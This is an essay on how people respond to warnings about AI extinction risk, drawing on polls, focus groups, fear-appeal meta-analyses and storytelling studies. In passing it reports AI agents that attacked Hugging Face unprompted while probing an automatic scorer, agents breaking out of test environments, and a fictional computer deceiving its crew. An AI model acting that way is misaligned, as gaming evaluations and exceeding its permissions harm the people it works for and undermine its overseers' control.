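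In 2023, 1,101 Americans told the research organisation Rethink Priorities whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. (They were a minority. In the organisation's earlier survey, 59 percent of people agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.)

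The most common reason, which 36 percent mentioned, was that other priorities mattered more, while 23.4 percent said that AI would not cause extinction and 21.6 percent said that it was not a threat yet. Some people gave more than one reason. Smaller groups said that humans would always control AI (8.8 percent) or that AI couldn't cause harm (5 percent).

Two of the three main reasons, "not yet" and "not extinction", are forms of psychological distance, the first in time and the second in likelihood. One respondent had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later everyone was still here. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. David Moss, who wrote the analysis, noticed that many people treated AI's current inability to cause extinction as enough reason not to worry about it now. They may have had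 other reasons they didn't write down, such as confidence that there would be time to react.

The objection about priorities is different because someone can accept that a danger is real and still rank it below others. The statement may have encouraged this objection by placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The organisers presumably chose it to show how serious the danger was, but it also gave readers something specific to reject. Moss points out that a person who rejects the comparison might still support action on AI.

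Younger respondents mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43.3 percent versus 27.8 percent), and many of their answers were about climate change. A campaigner speaking to students may therefore do better by leaving out the comparison and explaining why preparation has to start early.

People's stated reasons are not always their real ones, and these respondents were not a representative sample. Their answers are also three years old, so they are best read as a record of what people thought when few had seen AI do anything alarming. The belief that AI can only do what people program it to do would be harder to defend today, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do.

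### The executives and the incident

The research firm Engagious tested messages before and after it began using that incident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who listened to a case for regulating AI. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

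In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Distrust of technology executives is one possible explanation, although Musk is unpopular with American liberals.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most respondents hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals. Engagious again opened with everyday concerns such as jobs and children, which it had expected to build credibility, but it had not expected to need a real incident as well.

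This is encouraging for people who want to lead with demonstrated incidents, but it is weak evidence that the incident made the difference. Engagious reports no group sizes, and focus groups are usually small. It also had no comparison group and changed several parts of the script at once. Besides removing the executives and adding the attack, it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Engagious also added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. This may have made the speaker seem more sensible, which alone could have made the rest easier to believe.

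The news also changed during testing. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out on the first day, so people tested in August had two more weeks to hear that AI companies' own staff were worried.

The results therefore can't separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the incident. Conservatives might have responded just as well in August if Engagious had only removed the executives. A better test would randomly assign people to one of four otherwise identical scripts: one with the executives' warnings, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. If the incident works by itself, the script with only the incident should do better than the script with neither.

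It would also help to try other messengers. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites earlier work by Neri and Cozman, who argued that experts' public statements can raise awareness of threats, such as existential risk, that come more from expert discussion than from actual incidents. If experts are the only source for a threat, people who distrust the experts have little reason to believe in it. An incident gives them another reason, though they still have to trust whoever describes it. Another option to test is a long list of signatories, like the one ControlAI shows lawmakers.

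Support for regulation may also depend less on belief in catastrophe than campaigners assume. In the first round, respondents supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would follow the rules or that the government could enforce them.

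### Do film comparisons help?

People in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suspects that its script prompted these references by mentioning science fiction and Hollywood.

A film gives people a picture of something they have never seen, which could make loss of control feel less abstract, but the picture can be wrong. *2001* is fairly close to what AI researchers worry about, because a computer deceives its crew while pursuing a mission that people gave it. In *Maximum Overdrive*, by contrast, lorries come to life and run people over. Someone who has *The Terminator* in mind may decide that AI is harmless until it has a robot body, and two people in Rethink Priorities' survey objected that AI has no physical form.

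In the 2023 survey, only 2.9 percent of those who rejected the extinction statement, or about ten people, mentioned science fiction. More people could be dismissing the danger because it reminds them of a film, since "AI won't cause extinction" might be a politer way to say that. Still, the figure suggests that communicators needn't work hard to avoid the subject. When a listener mentions a film, saying what it gets right and then returning to the real event seems sensible. No one appears to have tested the same message with and without a film comparison.

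### Vivid stories and single victims

Another way to make a threat feel real is to describe one person it harms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of this that Tabi Ward ran for her honours thesis. Ward had 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the size of the problem.

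All the stories increased concern, but the ones about individuals increased it by about 0.06 points more, a small but statistically significant difference. Readers also found the stories about individuals more vivid, which statistically accounted for the extra concern. They did not feel that the risk was more controllable. However, Ward and her colleagues didn't vary vividness separately, so something else about the stories could have made them both more vivid and more worrying.

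The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of something from the news. A threat evidently doesn't need to have happened to hold people's attention, although nerve agents are real weapons and readers may have heard of poisonings.

The wider evidence on single victims is mixed. Psychologists have long claimed that people give more to one identified person than to a group they know only from statistics. According to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication studies, a 2024 replication by Maier and colleagues found no such effect. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 2,003 Americans. FORRT also lists that as a failed replication, because people were no more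 willing to contribute to an identified victim than to an unidentified one. Both replications were about helping and Ward's study was about concern, so they don't contradict it. But they suggest that communicators should rely more on vivid detail than on naming a victim.

Extinction is especially hard to describe in this way because its victims would include everyone and there have been none so far. A reader commenting on a copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* thought that AI takeover stories seem to backfire when they become too specific.

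### Stories about one's own life

People may take a danger more seriously if they are the victim in the story. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings lack this kind of personal connection. Research on other subjects shows that such a connection can be created. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about a disaster as if it had happened to them.

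Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. The system used each participant's answers to write an opening scene, predict how the event would affect them and plan a plot. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran one experiment on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on a cyberattack against satellites, with 894. They compared the system's personalised stories with two alternatives. Some people read a story on the same topic written by experts (a vignette), and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the personalised stories scored, in standard deviations.

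| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert-written vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Expert-written vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The seven-minute task had a moderate effect of 0.38 standard deviations, which means that the average person who wrote about the satellite attack felt closer to it than about 65 percent of those who read the vignette.

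The effect on closeness was almost the same for both topics, but the effect on policy support, measured against the vignettes, was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had firm opinions about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the science experiment, people who knew less about the topic also changed more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found the same pattern at the Harvard event on Soares and Yudkowsky's book, where estimates of the risk rose less among people who already knew the subject (a correlation of −0.38). If most people make up their minds about AI, making its dangers feel closer may do less to change what they support.

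The satellite experiment is more relevant here because it was about a cyberattack, though not specifically one that used AI. It was also the fairer comparison because both groups thought about how an attack would disrupt everyday life. In the science experiment, the vignette was about a girl whose doctors had cured her cancer, while the personalised group imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist.

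Many people had not realised how much they depended on satellites until they tried to describe an ordinary evening without them. About a third of the comments on what had worked well were about discoveries like this, often involving card and phone payments. A communicator could take a similar approach to an AI-assisted cyberattack by asking people how they would buy food if payments stopped for a week. It is much harder to think of an equivalent question about recursive self-improvement.

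Personal stories can also draw attention away from policy. Some participants became so absorbed in their own missed appointments that they forgot about science funding. Others wrote about a chaotic day without learning how an attack had caused it or how cybersecurity could help prevent another. Similarly, someone may write a moving story about catching an engineered virus without learning about DNA screening.

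Ashkinaze and colleagues measured people's views immediately afterwards, so the changes may not last. In some questions, they asked how easily people could imagine AI's effects on their own lives, which would naturally be easier for those who had just spent several minutes doing so. The researchers also acknowledge that the same technique could make an invented danger feel close.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than the general risk

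Detail makes a danger easier to picture and can also make it seem more probable. But when a detailed scenario is only one of the ways a general danger could happen, it can't be more probable than the general danger.

| What happens | Futures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Any AI-related catastrophe | 50 |
| An AI-related catastrophe that starts with an engineered pandemic | 15 |
| A pandemic that starts when a sacked laboratory technician uses AI to alter a flu virus and buys DNA from a careless seller | 2 |

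The story about the technician cannot be more likely than a catastrophe, because every future in which it happens includes a catastrophe. Each added detail leaves the probability the same or lowers it, yet the last line sounds the most like something that could happen.

In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. They asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. Their average was 3.1 percent, even though any flood that fit this description would also count as a North American flood.

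Experts also made the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than the broader event it includes. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

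Nobody in these experiments saw both versions, so each person's estimate could be reasonable by itself. People who read about Poland may have been reminded of a real danger that the others had overlooked. If so, their higher estimates weren't necessarily exaggerated, and the others may have underestimated the risk. Similarly, someone who has never considered how AI could contribute to a pandemic may put the risk too low until they read a detailed scenario of one way it could happen.

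But stories are a poor way to estimate how likely something is. Tversky and Kahneman add that people tend to judge an outcome more likely if it follows from a chain of likely steps than if it could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. An AI catastrophe could well be the second kind. If there are 50 routes to disaster and each has a chance of one in 1,000, each story will sound far-fetched, but the total chance of disaster is about 5 percent.

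Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning about extinction, suggested in *Burdensome Details* that futurists in his own field could produce detailed histories of the future that sound far more plausible than they are.

### What detail gains and what it risks

Adding details can make a threat more believable, but only if the details are believable themselves. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause or motive tends to make an event seem more likely when the cause or motive explains the event, seems fairly likely by itself and isn't obvious. In one experiment, students thought it more likely that a smuggler had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all.

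The account of the Hugging Face attack meets these conditions quite well. Hearing that AI agents attacked a company makes listeners wonder why software would do that. The explanation, that the agents were trying to find out how an automatic scorer worked, is surprising but easy to accept. By contrast, if listeners find every step of a story about runaway self-improvement hard to believe, adding steps gives them more to doubt. This may be partly why the detailed *AI 2027* seemed unrealistic to so many people.

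Ashkinaze and colleagues found that one specific detail, the 14-month wait for a specialist, was among both the most praised and the most criticised parts of the science story. Some participants said it made the problem real, while others thought no one with cancer would have to wait so long. The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible, or in one participant's words, "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The satellite stories still changed people's views more than the science stories did.

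The second consequence is that a listener who refutes the story may think they have refuted the whole risk. Suppose a communicator tells the story about the laboratory technician, and someone in the audience knows that the seller now screens every order. Those two futures can be removed from the table. Of the 998 that remain, 48 still end in catastrophe, so the overall risk falls only from 5 percent to 4.8 percent. But the story was the audience's only reason to believe in the risk, and they have just seen it refuted.

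A good objection can matter more than that. If the critic showed that AI can't help anyone start a pandemic, that would rule out all 15 pandemic futures and lower the risk to about 3.6 percent. Showing that AI progress was about to stop altogether might rule out most of the other futures too. The communicator therefore needs to work out whether an objection applies to one story, a whole threat or every threat, and should concede whatever it rules out.

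The simplest protection is to state the general risk first and present the story as one example of it. A second example that doesn't depend on the same assumptions also helps. DNA screening wouldn't stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment, so an audience that has stopped worrying about the technician would still have a reason to worry about loss of control. This takes longer and will make a duller speech, because each example gets less time and people remember one good story more easily than two short ones.

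## Does alarm lead to action or to dismissal?

A threat that feels real can frighten people. Some then look for a way to reduce the danger, while others stop listening. Psychologists have studied these reactions for decades, mostly with warnings about health. Their best-known theory predicts that people act when they are worried and can see something useful to do.

### Two judgments

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library*, a paper on encouraging people with sleep apnoea to use their breathing machines, explains that people who ignore the message don't go on to consider a remedy.

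If the threat seems serious, people then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who believe both tend to deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who are frightened but lack one of these beliefs tend to deal with their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, reject the message or play down the danger, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*.

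Imagine three people who read Coxon's post. The first thinks it sounds like a film and forgets it. The second believes it, knows of a bill that might help, and phones her representative. The third believes it at first but can't think of anything to do, and by evening decides that Coxon just wants attention. Forlini's friend, who asked what to do about the apocalypse and got no answer, risked reacting like the third.

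Two readers might both say that AI risk is all hype, one because they doubt the danger and the other because they want to avoid thinking about it. More evidence of danger could persuade the first reader but might only give the second more to avoid. Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to avoid reminders of death in a similar way, but Witte's model suggests that a believable remedy can prevent this.

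### What the health studies found

Fear appeals are somewhat effective on average. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) whose average effects range from 0.08 standard deviations, which is close to no effect, to 0.52, which is moderate.

Their own meta-analysis covers 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and measures what people did or intended to do. Fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the recommended action was effective, such as a statement that vaccination is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference.

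An earlier review that Bigsby and Albarracín summarise seems to contradict this. In it, interventions that raised belief in the response had an effect of 0.38, and those that also raised people's confidence in themselves had an effect of 0.98. The results may differ because the earlier review covered interventions that succeeded in raising confidence, while Bigsby and Albarracín covered messages meant to raise it, whether or not they did. Telling people that they can quit smoking doesn't necessarily make them believe it. The earlier review also had only seven or eight comparisons of each kind, and some of them weren't fear appeals.

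The evidence is mixed on whether frightening messages backfire when they offer no remedy. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which Witte co-wrote, found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. But a larger meta-analysis in 2015 found that fear appeals without a statement about efficacy were less effective on average than those with one, but did not backfire.

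Some psychologists think even this is too generous. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals, and seven groups of researchers published replies. Public health bodies also disagree with each other. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Both sides in the academic dispute accept that frightening people who feel helpless achieves little unless something also makes them feel less helpless.

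This question is hard to answer partly because researchers often measure what people say they will do rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals had generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study had checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

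### A danger that no individual can avert

A smoker who quits reduces her own risk of cancer even if nobody else quits, but no one can protect herself from an AI catastrophe in this way. Someone worried about AI can write to her representative, but the letter helps only if legislators respond, the law they pass is strong enough, and the companies obey it. If she is certain she can write the letter but gives each of those three steps a 50 percent chance, she will think the plan has about a one-in-eight chance of working, even before she considers how much difference one letter makes.

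If a reader believes she can write a letter but doubts that it would change the law or that the law would be enforced, telling her that the letter takes two minutes doesn't address her doubts. She would probably learn more from an example of a similar campaign that changed the law, or an explanation of how inspectors would catch a company that cheated. Some of the liberals in Engagious's focus groups had this doubt about enforcement. Bigsby and Albarracín's results are consistent with this, but their studies were about health, so they cannot settle the question for AI risk.

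The kind of action also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Scare Tactics Work?* describes a meta-analysis of 278 samples in which fear worked better for things people do once, such as attending a screening, than for things they must keep doing, such as dieting. People sign a petition once, but building the movement that Trippenbach and colleagues want requires them to keep turning up, so a campaign could collect many signatures through alarm and still have few volunteers a year later.

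Climate change is a closer parallel than smoking, since nobody can stop it alone. In a UK survey of 418 people that measured ten emotions, people who felt fearful about climate change supported climate policies more, while people who felt dread supported them less. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it doesn't show that either emotion changed anyone's opinion. Still, it gives communicators a reason to ask whether a warning leaves people afraid or resigned.

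### Fearful and hopeful messages about AI

An Oxford master's dissertation tested this more directly with a survey experiment. The researcher randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One dealt only with the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

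The fearful article raised perceptions of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among those who read the fearful article, 9 percent called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group, who read nothing. They were also a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". Readers found the fearful article less credible, however, which partly offset its effect.

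All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. Hope might help by persuading people that regulation would work. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think so, and people who thought so were more likely to support regulation. People who felt more fear also supported regulation more, so the hopeful article probably didn't work by calming readers down.

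Fear had a clearer advantage in building support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article increased support the most, and feelings of hope reduced it, perhaps because a reader who has just learned about progress on safety has less reason to want a pause. A group like ControlAI, which wants a ban, might therefore gain more from a frightening message than a group that wants safety tests would.

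These results also count against the idea that warnings about extinction simply make people lose interest. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read about AI risk or discuss it in the next six months, though nobody checked whether they did. One article can't represent all fearful messages, and the hopeful one differed in its information as well as its mood. The researcher also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and urged caution.

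A larger experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of about 400 words, one on AI's benefits and one on its risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education. The control group read only a short definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the risks article made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, twice as large a change as the benefits article made in the other direction. The risks article raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. Many people may already have favoured regulation, or it may be easier to make people dislike a technology than to convince them the government should control it.

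The article on risks also reduced people's trust in science to solve problems by 0.22 points, about as much as it increased support for regulation. That could be a problem for campaigners, who often ask the public to believe scientists.

The experiment may exaggerate these effects. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. This left 1,330 people in the control group and fewer than 900 in each other group. If the people who skipped the articles were harder to interest in AI, those who remained would have been unusually easy to persuade. The article was about AI's everyday risks, too. In an earlier experiment, people who read one sentence saying that AI could spell the end of humanity were only slightly less supportive of AI development than people who read nothing (55 percent compared with 58 percent).

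### An hour with Nate Soares

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and put counterarguments to him, before Soares took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin also wrote the survey report, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority also rose, from 73 to 85 percent.

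This audience was unusual, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent. The Harvard audience was asked to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates, but most of the difference must come from who chose to attend. The study also had no control group that answered twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have given higher numbers the second time because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who plainly wanted them to.

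The survey is least informative about people who were put off. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 have no matching second one. Most may have wanted to get home, but anyone who left early because they found Soares alarming or absurd would be among them. The ten self-described experts responded differently from the newcomers. None raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

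Wilson, who wants a mass movement for safe AI, reports a much larger effect in a pilot study. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79 percent of participants said they had become more concerned and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, only a third of people raised their estimate after an hour. The results probably differ because Wilson asked participants whether their views had changed. Polite participants will often say yes to that question, so detecting a real change requires ratings from before and after.

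### Concern, support and salience in the polls

Polls could show whether warnings have an effect outside experiments, but concern about AI, support for rules on it and the importance people give the issue can change separately. Concern seems to have been fairly stable for at least a year. In March 2024, YouGov found that 42 percent of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society and 27 percent expected positive ones. In March 2025, the figures were 40 and 29 percent.

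Later reports differ on the trend. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with an emphasis on six mostly Republican states, and describes concern as "growing rapidly". University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) found mixed views of AI, trends similar to those in their 2022 report, and no polarisation on the issue. Both findings could be right, since someone can become more worried about AI and still see benefits in it.

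Support for regulating AI was already high before the warnings of 2026. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, and participants read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, which they may never have thought about. But Quinnipiac University, which doesn't campaign on AI, found in April 2025 that 69 percent of respondents thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

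Far fewer people worry about extinction. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race, while 74 percent were concerned that it would concentrate power in technology companies. The polls used different samples and questions, but many Americans seem to want strict rules for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

People who see AI as more dangerous tend to want more caution. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. People chose regulations that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. That link with perceived risk is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that a frightening message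 would produce the same preference. Americans also showed no clear preference for international rules over national ones, which counts against the hope that alarm will build support for a treaty.

The salience of AI has more room to grow. AI ranked low in Trippenbach and colleagues' June 2025 poll. It ranked higher in a later Public First survey, but the two results aren't directly comparable.

These American polls all predate Coxon's resignation, so they can only provide a baseline for its effect. Measuring that effect well would require asking similar samples the same question before and after September 2026, using the same polling method. In 2023, 70 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in one national poll, but only 59 percent did in a poll by Rethink Priorities. An apparent 11-point rise after Coxon's post could therefore be due entirely to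 a change of pollster.

An open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", would probably be the most useful. Support for regulation can't rise far above 70 percent, but few people name AI without prompting. Repeating the question a few months later would show whether people were still thinking about AI once it was out of the news.

### Warnings that wear out

An audience can also grow tired of warnings. Most experiments show people a message only once, so they reveal little about the effect of repeated warnings. People who were frightened in 2023 and have since seen nothing terrible happen to them may find each new warning less alarming. If they have also never heard of a remedy that might work, the extended parallel process model would predict that they start avoiding the subject. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises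 communicators to move away from describing harm as inevitable and to explain how people can design AI for the public good. This could help with fatigue, because calling a harm inevitable implies that nothing can prevent it.

Much of the open dismissal in September 2026 seems to come from judgment rather than fear, though. A columnist in Salon wrote that it was "wise to be skeptical of hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals", called talk of AI escaping its makers partly an "investor pitch", and argued that climate change was the greater threat. The column also quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who thinks the "machine-god narrative" is meant to distract people from present harms. Both had considered the threat and judged it unlikely, or less urgent than others. Adding a remedy to the warning would probably not have changed their minds.

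Failed predictions are a more serious problem. Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation", in which people ignore a justified warning because they remember earlier ones that didn't come true. Warnings of extinction are especially vulnerable to this. Nobody would survive to see one come true, so audiences can only ever see the ones that haven't.

That record can be unfair to the speaker. If AI had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the danger would be extraordinary, yet there would still be about an 82 percent chance of ten years passing without one. An expert who gave the correct figure every year would probably seem to have been wrong ten times. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" makes this worse. He wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by then, but if that hasn't happened by 2031, people may not remember the "could".

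People who predict slow progress can lose credibility too. AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters expected in 2021, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In summer 2025, Marcus wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any domain in which large language models truly acted without human intervention, but a year later hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to.

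A communicator can reduce the risk by making some claims that people can check within a year or two, such as a prediction that agents will break out of more test environments. Correct predictions give the audience a reason to take the larger warning seriously, but the communicator has to accept that wrong ones give it a fair reason to doubt that warning.

### Do warnings speed up the race?

The most damaging response to a warning would be for powerful people to believe it and want the technology more. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that this has already happened. He thinks people who warned that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most tasks) was close gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that large language models were critical to the nation's survival.

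Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth turned to OpenAI, whose CEO, Sam Altman, signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who argues that people who spent years warning about uncontrollable machines had not considered what the current US government would do with a technology they had called the hinge of history.

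Marcus offers little evidence that the warnings caused any of this, so he is right to say "perhaps". ChatGPT and competition with China could explain much of the investment and military interest, and Hegseth may have wanted Anthropic's models because they were useful to his staff. AI executives also promoted their own products, so it is hard to separate the effect of that promotion from the effect of the publicity their critics gave them.

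Better evidence would show what the decision-makers were thinking. Marcus's case would be much stronger if investors cited warnings about superintelligence in their memos as a reason to buy, or if officials testified that such warnings had convinced them to seek control of the technology. It would be weaker if these people had made their plans before hearing the warnings, or if governments that paid little attention to the warnings pursued AI just as eagerly.

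President Trump's response in September 2026 shows how part of Marcus's argument could work. According to Salon, Trump called the AI apocalypse a "hoax", but he also told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and said that restraining AI would help China. A warning about superintelligence contains two claims, that the technology will be immensely powerful and that nobody may be able to control it. An official can accept the first and reject the second, which makes a race look like the sensible policy. However, warnings about extinction may not have influenced Trump's view of AI.

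The 2026 warnings also led to calls for restraint. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked for tools to slow AI development, and The Contrarian's columnist thought the alarm had made more lawmakers talk seriously about regulation. These responses would be hard to explain if warnings only made people want AI more. OpenAI's September decision to pause training its latest models is weaker evidence, because its own agents' behaviour had given it a more immediate reason to stop.

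This is compatible with Marcus's argument, which concerned the years before those calls. Early warnings could have helped attract money and military interest, and later ones could have encouraged restraint. Audiences also differ. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs put less emphasis on safety over innovation than others. A message that makes most of the public more cautious might therefore have less effect on the people who decide how fast to build AI.

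Warnings that lead with recursive self-improvement are probably the most likely to encourage a race, because they suggest that whoever starts the process first could stay ahead for good. Communicators who use them can at least explain to officials who notice only that advantage that a country gains nothing by being first if it loses control of its AI.
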